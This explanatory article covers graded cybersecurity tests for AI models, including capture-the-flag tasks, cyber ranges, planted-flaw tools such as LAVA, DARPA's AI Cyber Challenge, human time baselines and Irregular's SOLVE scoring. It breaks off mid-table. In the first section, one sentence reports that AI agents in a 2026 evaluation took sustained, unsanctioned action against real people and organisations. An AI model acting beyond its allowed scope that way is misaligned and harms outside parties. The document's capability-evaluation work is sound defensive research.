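# Graded cybersecurity tests for AI models: planted vulnerabilities, human baselines and capability curves

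## What is a graded cybersecurity test suite, and what is it for?

A graded cybersecurity test suite is a set of tests, ordered by difficulty, that measure how well AI models can attack computer systems without human help. Evaluators give the tests to successive models and record the conditions. Most of these models are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An easy test may consist of one badly configured web server, while a hard one may simulate a company's whole network, with barriers between departments and software that detects intruders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body established in 2023, runs such suites, as do AI companies and their contractors.

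A model that can find a flaw in a program can help a programmer repair it or a criminal exploit it, and the company that releases the model cannot easily tell which of them will use it. Evaluators therefore try to find out what attack skills a model has, preferably before its public release.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do something the system's owner meant to prevent. For example, a login form that passes a visitor's input to the database unchecked has a vulnerability in its code. A misconfiguration is a weakness in how someone set the system up, and it can exist even when the code has no flaws. For example, an administrator might copy a folder of backups onto a web server and forget to restrict access, which lets any visitor download the customer records in it.

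Some misconfigurations are harder to spot. In July 2026 AISI described one on its own research platform that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data by chaining five independent steps. One AI model found the path for less than £150 in usage charges. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Hardening means reducing such weaknesses. Administrators install patches, switch off services that nobody uses, cut each account's permissions to what its owner needs, and turn on protections. On the server with the open backup folder, they would close the folder and then check what else strangers can see on the machine.

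The most common test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, which evaluators borrowed from hacking competitions. The builder hides a string of characters, the flag, where a player can reach it only by solving a security puzzle, such as getting past the login page of a deliberately weak website. A program can then grade the attempt by checking whether the player returned the right string. But the result is binary, as Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) explained in his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, so a model that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that never found the first. Evaluators who want to know how far a model got have to define checkpoints or go through the logs.

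A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack takes many linked steps. For example, an attacker who controls one office laptop might find a saved password on it, use the password to log in to a file server, and discover there where the company keeps its payroll database. Moving from one machine to the next like this is called lateral movement. The ranges Ghanem described start with the attacker already inside the network, so they leave out the initial break-in. Evaluators try to seal their test environments off from the outside world, but they do not always succeed. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

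A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output, over many turns. AISI's early scaffold gave models a command line, a tool for running Python programs and a way to edit files. A better scaffold can raise a model's score considerably. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best scaffold of late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of software-engineering problems by almost 40% over a minimal one.

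The evaluator also sets a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of a word). For software tasks in its 2024 tests, AISI stopped a model after 300,000 tokens if an expert would need less than an hour, and after 10 million if the task was longer. AISI and Irregular, a security company that builds tests for AI laboratories, later found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. A score therefore depends on the scaffold and the token budget as well as the model, and a model may fail simply because its budget ran out.

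### From one web server to a guarded network

Three targets illustrate how difficulty rises. They are a simplification, because real suites contain dozens of tasks, and a very difficult puzzle on a single machine can be harder than an easy network. AISI sorts its tasks into bands from novice to expert.

The easiest target is a misconfigured web server, a single machine hosting one website where an administrator has made a mistake, such as leaving a backup folder open or a default password unchanged. The model has to examine what the server exposes publicly, recognise a textbook mistake, and take the one or two steps needed to exploit it, so the task mainly tests recognition. Irregular similarly describes its easy challenges as common vulnerabilities in an unfamiliar but not especially well-hidden place, and expects practitioners with limited experience to solve them.

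A hardened operating system removes that shortcut. The software is up to date, unneeded services are off, and no account has more rights than its owner needs, so knowing the common mistakes is of little use. The model has to investigate: guess where a weakness might remain, test the guess, drop it if it fails, and perhaps combine two weaknesses that are not enough alone. It also has to persist. According to Irregular, AI systems often mention the correct technique, then abandon it for a completely different one when their first attempts fail. Such a model would get credit for knowing the technique on a quiz, but not on a test scored only on capturing the flag.

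The hardest of the three targets is a segmented network with intrusion detection. Administrators divide such a network into zones, such as office computers, administration and research, and put firewalls between them so that a break-in in one zone does not give access to the others. Ghanem describes most CTF networks as flat, meaning that every machine can reach every other. False leads are rare in them, and a quick scan gives the player an idea of the whole network. In a segmented network, the model has to plan over a long sequence of steps. It must explore, recognize dead ends, go back, and use in one zone what it learned in another, perhaps from a stray document that reveals the layout of the rest of the network. Ghanem concedes that much of this is too dull for competition players, but he considers it valuable because he expects the bottlenecks that matter for real attacks to lie there.

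Intrusion detection is software that watches machines or network traffic and raises alerts on suspicious activity, such as a receptionist's account trying to open two hundred research files at three in the morning. When a test includes it, the model must avoid being noticed as well as find its way through the network, and these are different abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence of how much a model's scores on the two can differ. On single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, averaged 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evading detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 51%. A single combined score would have hidden that the newer model reached the maximum on the network challenges but barely improved at evading detection.

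### Baselines and trends

Evaluators use a suite to establish a model's baseline, a record of what it could do on known tasks at a known date, with a known scaffold and budget. (A human baseline is how people perform on the same tasks.) Developers can use the model's baseline to judge which safeguards it needs before release, and testers can compare the next version's results with this baseline. Ghanem says that AISI often gets only a short window of access before a model comes out, which is partly why it decided early on to rely on tests that a program can run and grade.

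The history starts in May 2024, when AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first technical results. It tested five models already in public use and identified them only by colour. The security part consisted of 83 public CTFs from Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF competition for high-school students, 12 public CTFs from a New York University competition for university students, and 10 private CTFs that experts wrote for the tests. A model had three attempts at each task and passed if it succeeded once.

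The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they sometimes reverse-engineered a file, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall.

People publish solutions to competition tasks, so a model might have seen the answers in its training data. AISI added the private tasks to check for this. The models did about as well on them, so AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results. That conclusion is reasonable, but with only 10 private tasks, one extra solution moves the score by ten percentage points, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal a modest advantage from leaks. The scope was also narrow, since all the security tasks were self-contained puzzles. AISI said it was still developing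 longer tasks in realistic settings.

Two and a half years later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, although its builders had not planted a route in. Irregular, however, reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two findings need not conflict, because hardening is a matter of degree and no common standard defines how much a target needs to count as hardened.

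Giving comparable tests to successive models also lets evaluators check whether capability is growing at the expected pace. They can compare each new model's result with the trend line through earlier models' results. AISI plots this trend using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's Trends Report puts the 50% time horizon for security tasks at less than ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. This implies a doubling time of about eight months, which AISI gave as an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster.

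ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models released after that were improving faster still. Task lengths that double every eight months grow nearly threefold in a year, while those that double every five months grow more than fivefold. Better models may not be the only reason for the change, because AISI has found that raising the limit on how much compute a model may use alters how fast the strongest models appear to improve.

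A suite stops serving either purpose once models solve nearly everything in it, which evaluators call saturation. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated its existing single-task tests, including tasks rated hard, while no model had yet solved any of its new multi-stage scenarios. GPT-6 Astra has since solved one scenario that earlier OpenAI models had failed to solve. Irregular sells the new scenarios, so it has an interest in declaring the old tests obsolete, but AISI, which sells nothing, has also moved from puzzles to ranges and then to harder ranges.

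### Who runs the suites, and who uses the results

AISI had tested more than 30 leading AI systems by the end of 2025, on security and other subjects such as chemistry and biology. It sometimes works with its US counterpart, CAISI, and the two assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI also relies on specialists to build its cyber ranges. On the web page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, published by the American security company SpecterOps, AISI credits the company with designing and building ranges that are foundational to its research on multi-step attacks. Irregular's customers include the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which use its suite to assess their own models.

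None of these evaluators is wholly independent of the companies whose models they test. Irregular counts the laboratories among its customers and thanks them as partners, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results, because Irregular keeps its suite proprietary and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to avoid helping attackers. Both have good reasons for this, not least that published tasks soon end up in training data, but as a result the public mostly sees summaries.

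The developers are the first to use the findings. After the May 2024 tests, AISI sent each company the detailed results for its own model so that it could improve the model's safety. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, draws on the results for its guidance. When AISI published its December 2026 results, the NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*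 reports that he acknowledged only the urgency of these measures was new.

Politicians cite the trend more than the individual scores. At the end of November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee about AI systems that could build their successors without human control. ITPro traces his remarks to AISI's research, including the shrinking doubling time for security tasks. That figure supports only part of the argument, because it tracks growth in the length of security tasks a model can finish alone. Showing that a model could design its own successor needs other evidence.

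## How are vulnerabilities planted, and how do testers know that a task works?

Builders check each task in several ways before they give it to a model, because a score means little if the task doesn't work. If nobody can reach the planted weakness, every model fails, however skilled. A model can also pass without the skill the task was supposed to measure if the builder accidentally leaves a second way in.

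### Choosing a goal and placing the weakness

The builder starts with a class of weakness, such as a missing permission check, and a goal that a program can verify, usually obtaining a flag (a hidden string). Irregular uses unguessable flags and counts an attempt as a success once the flag appears in the model's commands, their output or its answer. Some goals are harder to verify. Ghanem pointed out that to test whether a model can smuggle data out of a network or disturb a simulated industrial controller, the builder has to measure that effect directly.

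The simplest weakness to plant is a misconfiguration, such as an open folder, because the builder doesn't have to change the software. A builder can also install an old version of a component with a known flaw. Such a flaw is realistic because somebody once shipped it by accident, but its description is public, so a model may remember it from training instead of finding it. Writing a new application around a new flaw avoids that problem and gives the builder full control. But purpose-written programs tend to be small and tidy, whereas real ones contain years of unrelated code that can hide a flaw.

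Builders who want a new flaw in a real program have to insert it themselves, and doing so can break the program. When Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA* (2016), tried replacing a text-copying function with a less secure one throughout bash, a standard command-line program, bash crashed. Their tool, LAVA, makes much smaller changes. It runs a program on a sample file and tracks each byte of the file through the computation to find bytes that the program reads but barely uses. It then adds code that corrupts the program's memory if four of those bytes have one particular value. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so ordinary files almost never trigger the flaw.

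LAVA could plant a flaw in a program of 13,000 lines in about 15 seconds. By contrast, an earlier team had needed about six months to collect fourteen well-documented historical bugs. LAVA's main limitation was that it planted only memory errors. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) describes a later tool that inserts ready-made templates covering many classes of weakness.

The builder of a cyber range also has to place the clues. Some tools assemble ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses, but according to Ghanem, it is very hard to get a coherent story that way, where something found on one machine helps to explain another. AISI has therefore mostly built its ranges from scratch.

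### Checking that the task works

The builder next writes a reference solution, a complete record of how to solve the task, and runs it on the finished version to prove that a solution exists. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight bug-finding programs on software with planted flaws. One image decoder contained 97 flaws, and all the experiments together found one of them. The method that planted the flaws does not supply an input to trigger each one, so without reference solutions nobody can tell whether the other 96 were very hard to find or impossible.

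Running an input once may not show whether it triggers a planted flaw. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a planted flaw that caused a crash only on the second execution. The flaw was part of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, in which autonomous systems found and repaired flaws in real software. The organisers ran each submitted input 100 times by default, but some competitors' systems tested their inputs only once before submission and so discarded correct answers.

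The builder also needs a negative control, which is a copy of the task with the folder closed or the faulty line of code corrected, and everything else the same. The reference solution should fail on this copy, while the website or program should still work normally. If the solution succeeds, it relies on something other than the planted weakness.

Removing a weakness completely can be difficult, though. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding tools repair planted flaws from the competition. The researchers checked automatically whether each repaired program still compiled, no longer crashed on the known input, and passed its functional tests. Human experts reviewed the repairs that passed these checks and judged 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong. Some suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and others blocked only one path to the flaw. A builder who made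 a negative control with such a repair would see the reference solution fail and wrongly conclude that the weakness was gone. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), DARPA's organisers reviewed the submitted repairs by hand as well as checking them automatically.

People then try the task. A tester who gets stuck may have found a missing file or an unclear instruction, and one who finishes suspiciously fast may have found a shortcut. Ghanem noted that public hacking competitions supply hundreds of testers for free, but AISI has to find people to attempt the tasks it commissions itself.

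DARPA's organisers held three unscored rounds on a separate set of projects so that they and the teams could fix problems before the final. But one project in the final needed about a terabyte of disk space, which Zhang and colleagues think probably brought down two teams' systems. Those teams' later scores are therefore a poor measure of how well their systems could find flaws.

#### Unintended routes

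Even a solvable task may have solutions that its builders did not intend. In a task about finding software flaws, for example, a model might instead steal a user's password and log in. Irregular tries to remove such alternatives, but builders cannot foresee all of them. Even AISI's Zero Energy range contained a router error that nobody had planned.

LAVA's planted flaws could also be found by a shortcut. The program compares its input with the value that triggers a flaw, so that value has to appear somewhere in the program, and a bug finder can extract the program's constants and try them. Bundt and colleagues measured how much this helps AFL, a widely used fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and records which ones make it crash). AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws without a list of constants and 655 with one.

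A newer version of LAVA made the trigger depend on an equation in three values from the input, which should have been much harder to satisfy. Several fuzzers avoided this difficulty by setting two of the values to zero or one, which made the equation trivial.

These shortcuts also distort trends. In the first LAVA experiments, many popular bug finders detected only 2% of the planted flaws, according to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*. Two years later, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) cited experiments in which fairly simple techniques found every flaw in LAVA's public benchmark, because the flaws all followed one pattern. A trend line through those results would have greatly overstated progress in finding real bugs.

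#### Isolation and resets

Isolation is part of a task's design because misconfigured evaluations let models reach real organisations in 2026. AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines on dedicated servers. Ghanem said this gives AISI's engineers close control over the network and lets them install unpatched software fairly safely.

Evaluators also have to restore every machine to its original state between attempts, because a leftover file, password or open connection could make the next attempt easier. RAND, an American research organisation, has observed one model reusing another's progress.

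### Keeping tasks out of the training data

A task can pass all these checks and still measure memory rather than skill. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues warned in 2016 that public collections of bugs become less useful over time because developers tune their tools to find them. Published solutions to hacking tasks cause the same problem with language models, which can recall them. Irregular therefore develops most of its tasks in-house, and AISI commissioned its first private tasks before it adapted any public ones.

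DARPA's organisers had experts make most of the planted flaws by hand, modelled on past bugs. A model could not have read the exact solution beforehand, but it could have read about a very similar bug. Letting models draw on such familiarity is partly desirable in a security test, because human experts also rely on patterns they have seen before.

Keeping test tasks private conflicts with publishing them. DARPA promised to publish the competition's challenges so that others could examine and build on them, and any model trained after their release may have seen them. When Zhang and colleagues tested AI repair tools on the planted flaws, they used a model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final, so it should not have seen the flaws. Testers can't assume this of later models. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues wanted sets of planted bugs to be cheap enough to throw away after use,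 but a carefully built range costs far too much for that.

### One web server at three difficulties

Suppose a builder wants three versions of a web server that hosts a small online shop. In each version, the model starts as a visitor without an account and must return a random string stored in a customer record that only staff should see. The shop's pages, the model's tools, the token budget and the program that checks the answer are also the same in all three.

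| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weakness | An open folder containing a backup of the customer records | An outdated component with a publicly documented flaw | Two small flaws in the shop's own code, neither of which is enough alone |
| What the model has to do | Recognise a common mistake | Identify the component and apply what is publicly known about it | Work out how the shop behaves and combine two discoveries |
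| Reference solution | One or two steps | Several steps | A longer sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones |
| Negative control | The same server with the folder closed | The same server with the component updated | Two servers, each with one of the flaws corrected |

The hard version needs two controls because the builder claims that both flaws are necessary. If the reference solution still works after either flaw is removed, the task is easier than labeled.

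The builder should also run each reference solution on all three servers. Of the nine combinations, only the three that pair a solution with its own server should succeed. If the solution to the easy version also works on the hard one, the builder has left the backup folder exposed there too, and the hard version can be solved just as easily. To measure how much harder one version is than another, the builder also needs to know how well people do on each.

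### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, was an unusually large test with planted flaws. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 projects adapted from open-source programs. Because the projects used real software, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. To prove that it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw. The system could also submit a repair, which had to remove the flaw without breaking the program.

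DARPA first announced that the systems in its AI Cyber Challenge had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%), the figures given in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The competition's administrator later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63. According to DARPA's amended announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 (86%) and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

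In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and repaired 15, according to slides that programme manager Andrew Carney showed at the prize-giving (Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). They also found one unplanted flaw, in the database program SQLite (DARPA, 2024). Carney also gives the original total of planted flaws for the final, which was 70.

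The semifinal and final were different tests, so the rise from 37% to 86% is not a direct measure of improvement. The semifinal used five software projects and the final more than twenty, with different flaws. In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a repair only if it had first triggered the flaw itself. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final because it penalised systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Both percentages count a flaw as found if any team found it, so each individual system may have found a smaller share.

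Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws planted in the final's projects using an ordinary fuzzer and no language model. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repairs and the recognition of duplicates.

The teams' systems together found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, which is better evidence of what language models contributed. Some of these flaws sat behind encoded or compressed data, where random changes to an input rarely find flaws. However, 15 of the 22 were in tasks where the system received a recent code change and had to decide whether that change had introduced a flaw, which narrows the search considerably.

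### Estimating the flaws that nobody planted

The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, but nobody knows how many natural ones the software contained. Software testers have an old method for estimating such a number, called error seeding. They plant some faults, test the program, and see what share of the planted faults turns up. If natural faults are equally easy to find, the tests have caught the same share of those. The estimate is then:

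total natural faults ≈ natural faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found

In a worked problem from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers plant 100 faults and find 73 of them, along with 219 natural ones. The estimated total of natural faults is 219 × 100 / 73, or 300, which leaves an estimated 81 undiscovered.

For DARPA's final, the formula gives 18 × 63 / 54, or 21 natural flaws, so the systems would have missed only three. Using the original total of 70 planted flaws would give 23. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 natural flaws in the competition's records, 12 of which the systems had repaired. Using 25 instead of 18 in the formula raises the estimate to 29.

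All of these numbers are based on the assumption that natural flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, and Bundt and colleagues' experiments give good reason to doubt it. Their eight fuzzers found thousands of planted flaws but none of the 50 already publicly known natural flaws in the same collection of software, so error seeding would have estimated the number of natural flaws at zero.

Bundt and colleagues suggest that location may explain the difference. The planted flaws lay close to the code that runs on ordinary inputs, which fuzzers reach quickly. This is partly because LAVA plants flaws only in code that ran on its sample file, where it can prove that an input triggers them. Requiring a reference solution can therefore make planted flaws less like natural ones.

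DARPA's experts made their flaws by hand, so LAVA's bias may not apply to those flaws and could even be reversed. Andrews compared artificial and real faults in an earlier study and found that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. But that study measured how well sets of test cases exposed faults in programs, which is quite different from measuring how well an AI system finds flaws in millions of lines of code.

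The details of the competition suggest that its planted flaws were easier than natural ones. Of the 63 planted flaws, 30 were in tasks that showed the system a recent code change of 163 to 1,407 lines. The organisers also included changes with no planted flaw, to see whether the systems would find natural ones, and these ran from about 3,200 lines to over a million. A few planted flaws were labelled "flag", as in a hacking competition, and a system could repair them by deleting the labelled code.

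The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, although the organisers added some of them for the competition. OSS-Fuzz would probably have already found a natural flaw as easy to find as the 34 that the ordinary fuzzer found, so the remaining natural flaws were likely to be harder to find.

The planted and natural flaws also differed in programming language. About two-thirds of the planted flaws were in C programs, while 12 of the 18 natural ones that DARPA reported were in Java programs. A single detection rate for both groups is therefore hard to justify.

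Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) proposed a version of error seeding that allows planted and natural faults to differ in difficulty. It uses a known ratio between the rates at which testers find the two kinds, and they examined how sensitive the estimate is to that ratio. Nobody knows the ratio for DARPA's final, but a simplified calculation gives very different totals for different ratios. If the systems were half as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one, they found 43% of the natural flaws, and the 18 they reported imply a total of 42. If they were a tenth as likely, the total is 210.

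If natural flaws were instead easier to find, the estimate of 21 would be only slightly too high, since the total would be 18 even if the systems had found every natural flaw. But the estimate could be many times too low. Most of the evidence suggests that natural flaws were harder to find, so 21 is probably too low.

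## How is difficulty graded, and against which human performance?

Evaluators usually grade a task by how hard it would be for a person. Some ask how much experience the person would need, and others ask how long the person would take. The two measures can rank tasks differently. A beginner might need a whole day to search a server's records for one suspicious login, while an expert might need twenty minutes to find a flaw in an encryption scheme that the beginner would never find. The search takes longer but requires less experience, so which task is graded as harder depends on the measure.

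### Tiers of experience

AISI grades each task by the skill and experience a person would need to complete it. The four tiers are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice-level task calls for less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically calls for more than ten years.

Tiers make results easy to explain to people outside the field. In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By December 2025, the best models completed them half the time, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks. But a model that solves a few expert-level tasks, which people usually need ten years to learn to do, may still lack most of what those people know.

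Years of experience are also a rough measure of difficulty. Someone who has tested websites for ten years may be a beginner at reverse engineering, and the practitioner tier covers nearly everything between one year and ten. AISI rates each flag in its cyber ranges separately, because one network can contain an easy first stage and a very hard later one.

Competition organisers make similar judgements when they assign points to each puzzle. NYU CTF Bench, a test set built from New York University's student competition, uses the puzzle writers' own scores, which range from 1 to 500 points. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, points and labels like these are hard to compare when the tasks come from different sources.

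### Timing experts

Completion times could give a finer scale of difficulty. The evaluator gives an expert the same task as the model and records how long the expert takes to solve it. AISI relied on experts' estimates of these times for the trend it published in December 2025. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, by May 2026, AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained challenges and still used estimates for the rest.

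Estimates can be too high or too low. For example, an estimator who already knows the solution may forget how long it takes to rule out everything else. Timings have problems too, because experts vary. If two experts take four and ten hours, the average is seven, but a third who needs sixteen would raise it to ten. An expert who gives up has no completion time, and if the evaluator drops that attempt, the baseline includes only the people who succeeded and the task looks quicker than it is.

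The longest tasks have the weakest human baselines. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has only a few timings for them. A likely reason is the expert time required. The longest task takes 12 hours, so timing five experts on it would take 60 hours.

Yet AISI needs these six tasks most, because the strongest models solve nearly all the shorter ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its token limit. AISI calculates time horizons from these human times, so errors in the times carry over into the horizons. It still prefers human times to the alternatives because the times are more objective.

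### The first team to finish

Cybench, a widely used benchmark from Stanford University, takes its human times from four hacking competitions. It grades each task by its first-solve time, which is how long after the task's release the first team solved it. This method doesn't require hiring experts, and the times come from teams that were trying to win.

Irregular gives several reasons why first-solve times can mislead. Teams choose which puzzles to try first, so a simple puzzle worth few points might go untouched for hours. The team best suited to a puzzle may be asleep when it comes out. Some of the time may be spent running the solution, such as a long calculation, rather than finding it. Competitions also attract teams of different strength, so the same solve time in two competitions may not indicate the same difficulty.

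A first-solve time is also the time of the fastest team among perhaps a thousand, and several of its members may have worked on the puzzle together. A typical expert working alone would probably need more than an hour for a puzzle that the fastest team solved in one, so one hour in Cybench and one hour in AISI's suite represent different levels of difficulty.

### SOLVE: scoring a task without human trials

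Irregular created SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) to grade difficulty without the cost of human trials or the vagueness of labels such as "medium". Someone who knows the task and its solution answers a fixed set of questions about it. Formulas then turn the answers into four component scores and an overall score, which is normally between 0 and 10.

The table applies SOLVE to the hard version of the online shop from the previous section, in which the model has to combine two small flaws in the shop's own code. SOLVE covers only tasks in which the solver can read the code, so in this example the model can. The scores are illustrative and do not come from Irregular.

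| Component | What the scorer considers | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it is open to attack | 4 |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaws are, how many types there are, and how far apart the relevant pieces of code lie | 6 |
| Exploit development | How hard it is to turn the flaws into a working attack, how many techniques this takes, and how hard the attack is to deliver | 5 |
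| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the task requires, for example of cryptography | 2 |

Finding the flaws gets the highest score because neither looks dangerous alone. The expert-knowledge score is low because the shop uses ordinary web technology.

An early notice, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, states that SOLVE and its extension SOLVE+ combine scores in the same way. The longer article that followed, also called *Introducing SOLVE+*, gives the formula. For four components with scores c₁ to c₄, it is:

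score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ − 3)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting 3 makes a task with four zeros score zero. For the shop, the formula gives ln(54.6 + 403.4 + 148.4 + 7.4 − 3), or about 6.4.

Irregular rates tasks scoring below 4 as easy, 4 to 6.9 as medium, 7 to 8.9 as hard, and 9 or above as expert. The shop is therefore a medium task, although it was the hardest of its three versions.

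The formula keeps the total close to the highest of the four scores, because a task with one very difficult part is very difficult even if the rest is trivial. A plain average would be only 4.25. Lowering code analysis from 4 to 2 would reduce the total by less than 0.1, but a hint that lowered vulnerability discovery from 6 to 3 would bring the total down to 5.4.

#### Does SOLVE match human results?

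Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one puzzle. It scored 16 of the puzzles and calculated R², which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line (1 is a perfect fit). It put the number of teams that solved each puzzle and the first-solve time on a logarithmic scale. SOLVE scores had an R² of 0.83 with the number of teams, 0.79 with the authors' difficulty labels, and 0.72 with first-solve time. The number of teams and first-solve time had an R² of 0.88 with each other, and Irregular did not expect any score to do better.

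These are good results for a method that needs no human trials. But the sample is small, at 16 puzzles, and Irregular chose and scored them itself. The puzzles also all come from one competition, so they can't show whether scores are comparable between competitions, which was one of the main reasons for creating SOLVE.

The scores still depend on judgement, and Irregular concedes that different experts may score the same task differently. The scorer also has to know what the flaw is, so SOLVE can't grade a search for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

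### From single tasks to whole scenarios

SOLVE grades single puzzles, but an attacker on a network has to combine many steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a suite with three nested levels. Irregular turns real incidents into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires, then builds new environments around the trees.

- **Task:** The model has to show one skill, such as adjusting a piece of attack code. This level leaves out putting steps in order and adapting to what happens. For example, a model that starts with a password and the address of a file server doesn't have to find either.
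- **Path:** The model has to follow one branch of the tree through several steps, so it must plan and keep track of earlier discoveries. This level leaves out the rest of the operation, including the other branches.
- **Scenario:** The model has to carry out a whole attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty. Irregular calls this the campaign level. Some scenarios include simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, or meeting recordings that contain a password.

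Irregular acknowledges that even a full simulated scenario can't completely reproduce the defences and people of a real organisation, and that the suite doesn't yet cover several models working together in any depth.

A model that can do every step separately but can't connect them will look more dangerous in single-task tests than it is. Irregular argues that these tests underestimate the risk because they conceal models' failures to combine skills, but concealing those failures should lead to an overestimate. The tests would underestimate the risk if they missed something the model does well, such as planning.

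#### SOLVE+

Irregular extended SOLVE to grade scenarios on six capabilities. It kept vulnerability research and exploit development, and added reconnaissance, operational security (avoiding detection), social engineering (deceiving people) and planning. Written guidelines define each score. For example, in one part of the reconnaissance score, 0 means the task provides the target's exact address, while 10 means almost nothing is visible at first and the target actively resists exploration.

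Scorers rate every step of the scenario for each capability except planning. They use the formula above, adjusted for the number of scores, to combine each step's ratings into a step score, and then the step scores into a scenario score. They give planning one score for the whole scenario and add a fifth of that score to the scenario score.

Irregular demonstrates this on a ten-step operation that the American non-profit MITRE modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest steps scored 3.4 and 3.0, so each step is easy on its own, but the whole scenario scored a medium 5.4. The planning score of 4.2 added about 0.8, and most of the remaining increase came from adding up many easy steps. If all ten steps had scored 3.0, their total would have been about 5.3 before planning.

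Treating ten easy steps as harder than one is reasonable, because a single mistake can end the attempt. But the total also depends on how finely the scorers divide the operation. Two steps scored 3.0 each give a total of 3.7, while a scorer who treated the same work as one step might still give it 3.0. Irregular calls the total coarse and reports each step's score alongside it.

### Google DeepMind's suite

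In March 2025, Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), with results from a suite of 50 challenges chosen to match real attacks. The team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, and selected seven representative types of attack, such as phishing (tricking people with fake messages). They divided each type into the seven stages of the cyberattack chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's goal.

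Next, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill, because AI could make the most difference there. They used breach data from Google's security company Mandiant and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was in past attacks, relative to the others. They then chose 50 private challenges from the library of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The difficulty tiers came from expert judgement and comparison with public tasks.

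The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper exists in two versions, which give different counts of the challenges it solved:

| Tier | Meaning | Solved, first version | Solved, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Checks that the model can follow basic instructions | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
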